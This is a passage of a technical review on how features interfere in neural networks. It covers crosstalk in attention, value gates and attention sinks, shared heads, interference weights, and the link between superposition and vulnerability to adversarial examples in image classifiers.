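The attention score contains the wanted products x_A y_B and x_C y_D, but also x_A y_D and x_C y_B. The head therefore attends from A to D as strongly as from A to B.

Two pairs that share a channel can avoid this confusion if A and C have opposite signs in the query and B and D have opposite signs in the key. The unwanted products are then negative, and the softmax gives them little weight, much as a ReLU removes negative crosstalk in an antipodal pair. With three pairs in a channel, at least two must have the same sign, so some confusion is unavoidable. Franco and colleagues report how strongly features align with channels but not the sign of the alignment, so their results do not show whether the model used opposite signs when two pairs shared a channel.

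It is unclear how often this problem occurs in trained language models. Franco and colleagues examined heads in Pythia-160M that help complete a sentence with a name mentioned earlier. One to four channels were typically enough to account for the gap between the chosen token's score and the average score of the other tokens. This suggests that only a few pairs matter at a time, but a head could still use the same channels for other pairs in other texts.

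## Interference in attention values and shared heads

After an attention head has chosen which tokens to attend to, it copies information from them. It multiplies each token's activation vector by a third matrix, W_V, to get a value vector v_j. Its output at token i is

y_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

where a_ij is the attention weight from token i to token j. A last matrix, W_O, converts the result into an update to the activation vector of token i. The softmax makes the weights nonlinear, but the output is linear in the values, so the head has no threshold that could remove crosstalk from them. It passes on unwanted features as faithfully as wanted ones.

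The value matrix W_V can map some unwanted features to zero, but if the unwanted features span the whole activation space, mapping all of them to zero would map every activation to zero. Value vectors also have fewer dimensions than the full activation vector, which increases interference. In the smallest GPT-2, the crosstalk from 10 other active features in random directions is about 0.40 in a 64-dimensional head, compared with 0.11 in the full activation vector.

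Averaging over tokens helps only if most of them have the wanted feature. If a head attends equally to four tokens with independent crosstalk, the average contains half as much crosstalk as a single token. But if only one of the four has the feature, the signal falls to a quarter.

Because the attention weights add up to 1, the head also has to output something when no token is relevant. Trained models often limit this output by putting the unwanted weight on one fixed token, usually the first, and giving that token a short value vector. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

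### Abstention and noise filtering

In *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, Wang (2026) describes two separate abilities that attention lacks. Abstention is the ability to attend to nothing, and noise filtering is the ability to weaken a value vector based on its contents.

A value gate partly fills both gaps. It multiplies each value vector by a number g_j between 0 and 1 that depends on that vector. Wang rewrites the gated output as

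Σ_j a_ij g_j v_j = Z_i Σ_j ã_ij v_j

where Z_i = Σ_j a_ij g_j and ã_ij = a_ij g_j / Z_i. The new weights ã_ij again add up to 1. A value gate therefore redistributes attention among the tokens and then shrinks the whole output by Z_i. For example, if the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the gates are 1, 0.1 and 0.1, the new weights are 0.91, 0.05 and 0.04, and Z_i is 0.55. If all three gates are 0.1, the weights stay the same and the output shrinks to a tenth, which is close to abstaining.

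The identity also shows that such gates multiply the signal and the crosstalk in a value vector by the same number. They can therefore shrink the contribution of a token whose value vector is mostly crosstalk, but they cannot reduce the crosstalk in a vector without reducing the signal in proportion.

To measure the two effects separately, Wang built a mechanism for abstention and two for filtering:

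- The sink logit adds e^b to the denominator of the softmax, where b is a learned number for each head. This is equivalent to adding an imaginary token with a score of b and a value of zero. If b is 0 and ten tokens each score −3, their weights add up to only 0.33.
- The norm gate depends on the length of the value vector: g_j = σ(8(|v_j|/√d − τ)), where σ is the sigmoid function, d is the width of the head and τ is a learned threshold.
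- The projection gate depends on the direction of the value vector as well: g_j = σ(u · v_j + c), where the vector u and the number c are learned.

Wang trained language models with about 10, 50, 124 and 350 million parameters on educational web text, using three random seeds for each design. Designs with the same seed received the same data in the same order. The table gives the average reduction in loss, in nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms), with standard errors.

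| Change | 10M | 50M | 124M | 350M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink logit added to the ordinary model | 0.0185 ± 0.0033 | 0.0068 ± 0.0003 | 0.0052 ± 0.0025 | 0.0103 ± 0.0084 |
| Norm gate added to the ordinary model | 0.0037 ± 0.0026 | 0.0069 ± 0.0008 | 0.0059 ± 0.0012 | not trained |
| Projection gate added to the ordinary model | 0.0113 ± 0.0029 | 0.0094 ± 0.0011 | 0.0091 ± 0.0011 | not trained |
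| Norm gate added to the sink-logit model | −0.0008 ± 0.0013 | 0.0030 ± 0.0009 | 0.0036 ± 0.0006 | 0.0084 ± 0.0039 |
| Projection gate added to the sink-logit model | 0.0036 ± 0.0008 | 0.0065 ± 0.0016 | 0.0054 ± 0.0012 | 0.0089 ± 0.0027 |

Wang treats the first row as the benefit of abstention and the last two rows as the benefit of filtering. Wang concludes that filtering's share of the benefit grows from almost nothing at 10M to equal abstention's at 350M. The growth is fairly clear for the norm gate. For the projection gate, Wang describes the benefit at 10M as zero, but the measured value is 0.0036, more than four standard errors above zero.

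The equal share at 350M is much less certain. Across three seeds, the sink logit reduced the loss by 0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026, and adding the projection gate then reduced it by 0.0115, 0.0034 and 0.0118. Filtering contributed several times as much as abstention in two runs and far less in the other. The effects are also small. The best design at 350M lowered the loss by 0.019 from 3.03, which reduced perplexity (e raised to the loss) by about 2%.

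Wang describes the two benefits as largely additive, with a small overlap. The overlap is small in nats, but it is a large share of the projection gate's benefit. At 10M, the gate reduces the loss by 0.0113 in an ordinary model but by only 0.0036 in one with a sink logit, about two thirds less. At 124M, the reduction is about 40% smaller with a sink logit.

In another test, Wang applied the norm gate to the attention weights and then rescaled them to add up to 1, which removes the factor Z_i. The gates stayed almost fully open, and the loss changed by at most 0.0017 at any model size from 10M to 124M. This shows that the benefit of a value gate depends on shrinking the output, and that redistributing attention is not enough. Wang counts the shrinkage as filtering because the values determine it, but concedes that loss measurements cannot separate the removal of interference from other uses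 of the shrinkage.

The sinks help explain why abstention added less to the 124M models than to the 10M ones. The ordinary 124M model put 6% of its attention on the first token and shortened that token's value vector to 0.42 of the typical length, which approximates abstention. The effect was stronger in the ordinary 350M model, at 11% and 0.36. With a sink logit, attention on the first token fell below 1% and its value vector returned to normal length, while the imaginary token received 31% of the attention at 124M and 53% at 350M. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has a sink logit in every head, puts 34% to 48% of its attention on the imaginary token, depending on the layer type.

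### What the gates remove

Wang used a synthetic task with known features. A single head received 64 items, each containing one feature stored in 64 dimensions, and had to identify which of 16 relevant features were present. Each item contained a relevant feature with probability 0.15. There were between 64 and 512 features in total. The keys were random tags, so the head could not select items by their content and had to spread its attention over all of them.

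On average, about 54 of the 64 items are irrelevant. If their directions are random and the head attends equally to every item, a tied readout has crosstalk about 0.92 times as large as the signal from one relevant item. In the experiment, the ordinary head's errors rose quickly as the number of features grew, and fixing the sink logit at b = 0 did not help. The norm gate was nearly as accurate as a head trained with all irrelevant values set to zero. When the keys revealed the content, the gate's advantage disappeared because the head could attend to the relevant items.

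The task suits a value gate unusually well because each item is either entirely relevant or entirely irrelevant. A token in a language model has many active features, and only one may be relevant to a given head.

To test the language models, Wang added artificial interference to their value vectors. For every head and text, Wang selected the shortest quarter of the value vectors and added to each one a scaled copy of a value vector from elsewhere in the data, usually another text. The scale, or dose, was relative to the median length of the head's value vectors. The table gives the increase in loss for the 124M models.

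| Design | Attention on corrupted values | Dose 0.4 | Dose 0.8 | Dose 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36% | 0.110 | 2.63 | 4.95 |
| Sink logit | 20% | 0.021 | 0.13 | 3.16 |
| Norm gate | 44% | 0.042 | 4.40 | 6.82 |
| Projection gate | 22% | 0.029 | 0.26 | 1.89 |
| Sink logit and projection gate | 19% | 0.020 | 0.18 | 1.77 |

The sink logit filters nothing, so its protection must come from attending less to the corrupted values. The model with the norm gate attends to them more than the ordinary model does, but its loss rises less at the lowest dose shown. At higher doses, it does worse than the model without a gate because the added interference makes the value vectors long enough to pass the threshold. The projection gate has a similar weakness. When Wang corrupted half of the values along the gate's learned direction at a dose of 0.4, the loss rose by 0.56, compared with 0.05 for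 a random direction.

Interference that resembles real values does much more harm than random noise. When half the values were corrupted at a dose of 0.4, vectors from elsewhere raised the ordinary model's loss by 0.48, while random noise of the same length raised it by 0.03. In six Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, vectors from other texts also did more harm than random noise at doses up to 0.8, but the difference was smaller.

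These tests used one seed per design and show that gates can block deliberately added interference. It is less clear whether they mainly block natural crosstalk. At 124M, token identity alone explained about 80% of the variation in the gates. They were most closed for newlines, punctuation and words such as "the" and "and", and most open for words such as "which", "not" and "can". A gate can reduce unwanted input to a head by closing for commas, without detecting crosstalk between features.

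### Other explanations for gated attention

Several groups had already found that gates improve attention, but they explained the improvement differently. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 30 designs, mostly in models with 15 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active at a time. The best design multiplies each coordinate of a head's output by a gate computed from the current token.

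| Change to the attention layer | Perplexity | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7% |
| Gate on the output | 5.761 | 4.8% |
| Gate on the output, limited to values between 0.5 and 1 | 5.900 | 45.1% |
| Gate on the output, the same for every input | 5.917 | 36.4% |
| Gate on the values | 5.820 | 29.7% |
| RMSNorm on each head's output, no gate | 5.847 | not given |

Qiu and colleagues give two reasons for the improvement. Without a gate, W_V and W_O act as a single linear map whose rank is at most the width of the head. The gate adds a nonlinear step between them, which allows more varied outputs. Most gate values are also close to zero, so the gates can remove information irrelevant to the current token.

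Their results are hard to explain by abstention alone. A gate that never falls below 0.5 cannot silence a head and leaves the sink almost unchanged, but it still provides nearly half of the improvement. RMSNorm provides about two thirds. It gives a head's output a roughly constant size, which is the opposite of abstaining. It also acts after the tokens have been averaged, so it can't filter them individually and doesn't fit Wang's classification of added nonlinearity as noise filtering. Some of the improvement probably comes from a third source, such as the more flexible map that Qiu and colleagues describe or easier training.

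*Value-State Gated Attention for Mitigating Extreme-Token Phenomena in Transformers* (Bu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) argues that when a head puts unwanted attention on one token, training shortens that token's value vector to limit the damage. Attention on that token then does less harm, so the head puts even more there, and the two changes reinforce each other. A gate computed from the value can limit the damage by closing, which removes the pressure to shorten the vector. In a model with 125 million parameters, this gate lowered perplexity from 15.95 to 15.49, while a learned sink lowered it only to 15.92. In BERT, an older type of language model, the gate made no difference to perplexity.

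The studies disagree about whether a value gate removes sinks. Bu and colleagues found that it did in a small artificial task. In Wang's 124M models, the projection gate left 7.1% of attention on the first token, slightly more than in the ordinary model. Qiu and colleagues also found a substantial sink with their value gate. The gate in Wang's models replaced the short value vector but left the sink in place. The first token's value vector kept its normal length, which fits the explanation by Bu and colleagues.

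A gate computed from the current token can close for one query and open for another. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained models with 7 billion parameters and found that such gates removed sinks when each head had its own gate. Gates that depended only on position or the original token embedding left strong sinks. Perplexity barely changed, which suggests that at this size a sink already provides most of the benefit of an explicit abstention mechanism.

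Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, measured how output gates affect the pattern that a sink creates across a head's outputs. With differences in overall size removed by rescaling, patterns closely aligned with the sink kept 74% of their strength, and weakly aligned ones kept 94.5%. The gates therefore weaken closely aligned patterns more, but the measurements don't show how much of the improvement in loss comes from this.

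Some sinks also carry useful information. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of sink in image models: those with very short value vectors, which let a head do nothing, and those with normal value vectors, which send the same information to many positions. Gating eliminated the sinks that do nothing but increased the number that send information. Researchers therefore can't reliably tell whether a head is doing nothing from the amount of attention on a sink unless they also check the value vectors.

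*A Statistical Theory of Gated Attention* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for gates to help: under its assumptions, ordinary multi-head attention needs exponentially many examples to recover the functions its heads should compute, while gated attention needs only polynomially many. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that researchers still poorly understand how gating changes training. Interference in the values is plausibly part of the explanation, but these studies did not measure crosstalk between known features in a language model's values.

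### Three phrases in two heads

In the cases so far, each head performs a separate operation, and the interference comes from the tokens. In attention-head superposition, a layer spreads one operation over several heads, which can then also interfere with one another.

The simplest examples are skip-trigrams, in which an earlier token and the current token together predict the next one. After "take", the current token "into" suggests "account", "by" suggests "surprise" and "for" suggests "granted". A single head cannot make all three predictions correctly, because the value it copies from "take" is the same whichever token is current, so attending to "take" makes the same next tokens more likely each time.

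Two shared heads can handle all three. Suppose that with all its attention on "take", head 1 adds 1 to the score of "account", 0.7 to "surprise" and 0 to "granted", while head 2 adds 0, 0.7 and 1. Any attention a head doesn't put on "take" goes to a sink with a value of zero.

| Current token | Attention on "take" in heads 1 and 2 | Score of "account" | Score of "surprise" | Score of "granted" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
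| into | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| by | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.7 |
| for | 0, 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |

The right word has the highest score in every row. If the value matrices make all the scores 20 times as large, the softmax gives the right word a probability above 99%. Each score is the inner product of two pairs of numbers, one for the current token and one for the predicted word. The two heads therefore act like the two hidden dimensions of the toy autoencoder, and the scores of the wrong words are crosstalk.

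Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) reports that training can produce attention heads that share operations. The experiment used small one-layer transformers and random token sequences in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. When there were more incompatible skip-trigrams than heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads. The task almost forces this outcome, because one head cannot separate two incompatible skip-trigrams, so the result is only weak evidence about whether heads share operations when they have a choice.

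### Five attention features in two heads

In January 2024, Anthropic described a model closer to the toy autoencoder, in a note that also points to related discussions by Larson and by Greenspan and Wynroe. The data came from five "attentional features", each with its own attention pattern A_i and its own copying matrix O_i, which determines what it copies. The model had to reproduce their combined output with only two heads. It learned two numbers for each feature, m_i, that set the feature's share in each head, and used them to mix both the patterns and the copying matrices. If X contains the activation vectors, the output before a final ReLU is

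Σ_i Σ_j (m_i · m_j) A_i X O_j

The terms with i = j are the intended operations. In the terms with i ≠ j, the model attends where it should for feature i but copies what it should for feature j. The inner products m_i · m_j form a Gram matrix, as in the toy autoencoder, and the five learned pairs of numbers formed a geometric arrangement similar to the autoencoder's.

The model showed clear signs of superposition only when the copying matrices were sparse. This is probably because a dense matrix produces unwanted output in nearly every coordinate whenever another feature attends to something, whereas a sparse matrix affects only a few. The model received the five attention patterns as input and could subtract one from another, which a softmax head cannot do with its attention weights. It therefore shows when sharing would be worthwhile, but not that real heads can learn to do it.

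### Evidence from trained models

*Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) tested for shared heads in an 18-layer transformer. The researchers trained a replacement for one attention layer with 100,000 learned features. Each feature detects something at one token and moves it to other tokens using its own mixture of the layer's attention patterns. They also trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features also looked worse and more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated.

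Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues call this a "moderate update" towards attention-head superposition, which seems right. The result shows that mixtures of heads describe the layer more economically than single heads do. But a mixture can always reproduce a single head, so with ideal training the version restricted to single heads could not have done better. It could also do worse if several heads performed nearly the same operation as backups for one another, even with no shortage of heads. The test did not measure whether features sharing a head interfere with one another, and it took the attention patterns as given.

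They also found signs of sharing between layers. A sparse autoencoder trained on the values of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders to reach the same error. They had chosen these layers because both contained clear induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, so the layers may simply have contained much of the same information.

In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated how many operations are spread over several heads. They replaced each 12-head attention layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 units that each write along one direction, with 64 active per token. They then counted how many of the original heads they needed to account for 90% of each unit's output. About half the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three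 and the rest needed more. Elsewhere, they say that about 25% of units are spread over several heads, which matches the share that needs at least three.

One unit predicts "you" when a phrase repeats, and it came almost equally from two heads in the same layer. Both are induction heads, so this example could reflect duplication as well as superposition. The units also share query and key matrices in groups of 64, and the replacement leaves about 11% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained, so the exact proportions may change with a better method.

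A model trained on known tasks gives clearer evidence that a shortage of heads leads to sharing. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) studies attention layers trained to solve several regression problems from examples in their input. With two heads per problem, each pair handled one problem. With three heads for two problems, all three contributed to both. Backup heads cannot explain this change, because the sharing arose when the model had too few heads to give each problem its own pair.

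## Interference that remains in trained networks

Thresholds, gates and softmax competition suppress crosstalk while a network runs, but the overlaps that cause it stay in the weights. Researchers can test how much the overlaps still matter by removing single connections and measuring the change in loss, or by searching for inputs on which the leftover crosstalk adds up.

### Virtual weights

A virtual weight is the effective connection between two features, found by multiplying the weight matrices between them. If one layer writes feature j along w_j and a later layer reads feature i along v_i, the virtual weight from j to i is v_i · w_j. In the toy autoencoder, the virtual weights are the entries of the Gram matrix. The autoencoder's task is to copy each feature to its own output, so it needs only the n diagonal weights.

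When features share dimensions, the network gains connections that the task does not need. For 100 features with unit directions in 20 dimensions, the lower bound on total squared overlap implies a typical unwanted weight of at least about 0.2. Unwanted connections also arise when the network needs some other pattern of connections, because that pattern usually has a rank higher than the number of dimensions. Training also can't correct one virtual weight without changing others, because many of them depend on the same parameters.

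### Interference weights in a toy model

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied these connections in a toy autoencoder with 100 features, 20 dimensions and an activation probability of 0.02. They offer two main definitions:

- The ideal weights are those the model would have if it did not need to share dimensions. Interference is the difference between the observed weights and the ideal ones.
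- A weight is real if setting it to zero raises the loss. It is an interference weight if setting it to zero lowers the loss or makes no difference.

The two definitions can give different results. If sharing shrinks a useful weight from 1 to 0.8, the missing 0.2 is interference under the first definition, while the whole weight is real under the second. Both definitions take a lot of computation to apply to a large model, because the number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features.

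Olah and colleagues then trained a second model from a different random seed and compared the two models' weights one by one. The real weights were clearly positive in both models, but the interference weights in one were independent of those in the other, as expected if the random start determines which features overlap. They had stopped training early because this gave results more like those from language models. With full training, the real weights agreed perfectly, while the interference weights became more regular but still differed between seeds.

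### Why size alone is a poor guide

In that model, one could find the real weights by keeping only the large ones. But in a one-layer language model that Anthropic studied in 2023, the real and interference weights of a feature for base64 text (binary data written as letters and digits) were similar in size.

Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap with 128 features in 16 dimensions. The model had to compute ReLU(Ax − 0.1), where the matrix A connects features only within eight blocks of 16. About a tenth of the weights in each block were nonzero, with values between 0 and 1, so A contained about 200 of the 16,384 possible connections. Random directions in 16 dimensions typically overlap by 0.25, and about a quarter of the nonzero weights in A are smaller than that.

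Interference weights can also be large because they do no harm. In another experiment, the features formed two sets that were never active together. Weights between the sets varied more than weights within them, and some were very large and negative. A ReLU removes the effect of a negative weight on an absent feature, so shrinking the weight would do little to reduce the loss.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, repeated the 128-feature experiment and trained a mask to rank the weights by how much they help when kept together. This ranking identified real weights far better than size did, and better than estimates based on how often the features were active. Keeping only the top-ranked weights gave a lower loss than keeping all of them, so the discarded weights had, on balance, increased the loss. However, the researchers had to freeze the matrix that compresses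 the features to reproduce the original pattern, which prevented training from rearranging the feature directions.

### A one-layer language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for the same thing in a one-layer transformer trained on text and code. The model has 256-dimensional activation vectors, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its neurons with a transcoder, an auxiliary network that reproduces the neurons' combined output from 4,096 sparse features. Then they multiplied out every path between tokens, positions, features and output scores. This gave each pair of endpoints its own virtual weight, for a total of about 331 million.

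They scored these weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's predictions change without the weight. For a weight w that ends at the score of token j, it is

½ w² E[s² p_j (1 − p_j)]

where s is the activation at the start of the connection, p_j is the probability that the model gives to token j, and E is the average over the text. A large weight is ineffective if its target is never plausible when its source is active. For example, suppose the source is a token that makes up a thousandth of the text. A weight of 2 to a token with probability 0.1 has an effectiveness of 0.00018. A weight of 4 to a token with probability one in a million has an effectiveness more than 20,000 times lower.

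Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is set to zero. At a single position, the loss changes by

log(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw)))

plus sw if j is the correct next token. When s and w are positive, the logarithm is negative, so removing the weight lowers the loss unless j is correct. A positive weight towards a token that never comes next can therefore only do harm.

The model has an interference weight from "IN" to "utions". It is the largest direct weight from "IN", even though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. The weight does little damage because other paths lower the score of "utions", and the model can still complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, in which "E" follows "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, the weight to "T" came first and the weight to "E" second. The weight to "utions" was about a thousandth as effective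 as the top weights.

Adding the paths together also filters out errors. For the last letter of ACETYLCHOLINE, the highest score goes to "Mrs" on the direct path, "ely" on the attention path and "ATION" on the neuron path. Only "E" scores fairly well on all three.

The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text were helpful, so a weight's size is not always misleading. But the largest weights of a feature for French word endings connected it to Arabic-script tokens and were ineffective or harmful. A feature for newlines had its largest positive weights from token positions, and input through attention cancelled nearly all of their effect.

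### How much of the interference matters

Turner and colleagues removed the least effective weights first and measured the loss on new text, which started at 3.38 nats.

| Weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 (under 0.1) |

Removing 99% of the weights, which leaves about as many as the original model had parameters, made performance much worse. Most of the weights that could be removed with little harm to performance had little effect to begin with, so the loss did not fall as it did in the toy model.

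The harmful weights are a separate group. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, the total harm was about 8% of the total help. Scaled up to all 331 million weights, the harm comes to roughly 0.5 nats if their effects are additive. This estimate is rough because a few large weights dominate such sums and weights interact when several are removed. Within each type of connection, the most helpful weight had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. Training therefore seems to remove the worst interference and leave many small errors.

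Some of the harmful weights may instead reflect incomplete training, since the loss was still falling when training stopped. The model has no normalization layers, so every path is a fixed product of matrices. With normalization, a single number would describe a connection less exactly.

Removing interference also did not make the model simple. About 48% of the sampled weights were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They suspect a better choice of features is necessary, such as one that groups tokens by language or part of speech.

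### Adversarial examples as a test of the filters

These measurements average over ordinary text, where crosstalk is mostly small and mixed in sign. But an attacker can choose the small changes in an adversarial example so that the crosstalk all has the same sign.

In the earlier example with 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions and 10 of them active, ordinary crosstalk almost never reaches a threshold of 0.5. But an attacker can change every feature slightly, in proportion to its overlap with one absent feature. The absent feature's readout then moves by √(n/m), or about 3.2, times the length of the change. A change of length 0.16, or 5% of the input's length, is enough to cross the threshold, and it changes a typical feature by less than 0.002. If the features didn't overlap, the change would have to be about three times as long.

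Shi and colleagues report that Elhage and colleagues saw vulnerability rise more than threefold in their toy model as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended that experiment to 100 features in 20 dimensions, using a more standard attack that follows the slope of the loss. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, but it dipped when the features formed antipodal pairs. The amount of superposition therefore does not alone determine vulnerability, and Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the overlaps also matters.

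Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025). Their network had to decide which of several classes had the most evidence in its input, after compressing the input into fewer dimensions than there were classes. They could recompute the true answer after each change to the input, so they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the true one.

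If E is the matrix that compresses the input, the best attack from class a to class b changes the input in the direction

Eᵀ(w_b − w_a)

Because of overlaps, this direction includes evidence for unrelated classes. Attacks found by search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this direction. That match is weak evidence on its own, because the formula holds for any linear network, with or without superposition. The control is more convincing because when the network had one dimension per class, the directions became orthogonal and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

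Overlaps between features also explained when an attack on one network worked on another. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different seeds arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations between the inputs led every network to nearly the same arrangement, 98% of attacks transferred.

### Image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues next trained vision transformers, which classify images, with a narrow layer before the output. They used the overlaps to predict how attacks would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target. For ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. So interference shapes the attack when the layer is narrow. But Shi and colleagues point out that robustness to attacks stayed low at every width.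 So interference in the output layer cannot be the main reason these classifiers are vulnerable, though interference in earlier layers may contribute.

Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to study earlier layers of ResNet18, a standard image classifier. A strong attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if crosstalk made many features falsely appear active. A simpler attack raised it only to 128. They also found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. They took this as a sign of less superposition, but activations could be easier to reconstruct for other reasons.

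### Does robust training reduce superposition?

If interference causes vulnerability to adversarial attacks, training on adversarial examples should reduce the interference. It did in Gorton and Lewis's toy models, where the average overlap fell by about half. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* attributes the fall to the models dropping features that attacks can easily overwhelm, which leaves fewer features to store.

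The clearest evidence for that account is the experiment in which adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* caps weak features at 0.2 and strong ones at 6, and limits each attack to a tenth of the average input length. At 90% sparsity, that allows a change of about 1, five times the largest value of a weak feature. An attack that large would outweigh a weak feature even if the feature had its own dimension. The experiment therefore shows that robust training can reduce superposition, but not that interference made the dropped features vulnerable.

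Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that robust training does not always reduce superposition in image classifiers. With robust training, the measured number of effective features roughly doubled for some two-class tasks and fell by up to 60% for ten-class tasks. It tended to rise in wide networks and fall in narrow ones.

The count is also an indirect measure. It takes each sparse autoencoder feature's share p_i of the total activation and computes

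F = e^(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

For 100 equally active features, F is 100. If one of them accounts for half the activation and the others share the rest equally, F falls to about 20, although the network still has 100 features. A change in F can therefore reflect a change in how evenly the network uses its features.

### Other explanations of vulnerability

Older explanations of adversarial examples do not require superposition. One is that small changes to thousands of pixels add up in any network that is close to linear. The arithmetic is the same as above, with pixels in place of features. Another is that networks rely on patterns that predict the right label but that small changes can destroy.

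Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a geometric cause of adversarial examples. They sampled images that a network confidently assigns to one class, such as "cat", and most of them looked like noise. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, these images varied along about 3,060, while natural images of a class varied along only about 20 by a similar estimate. Almost any image is therefore close to one that the network would classify as a cat. Across 18 networks, those whose confidently classified images varied along fewer dimensions were more robust, as this explanation predicts.

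Superposition could contribute to such large regions, but they can occur without it. Even a linear classifier with orthogonal class directions assigns a full-dimensional region of its input space to each class. Gorton and Lewis note that telling these causes apart in a large network would require changing its superposition directly, and that no method for this exists yet.
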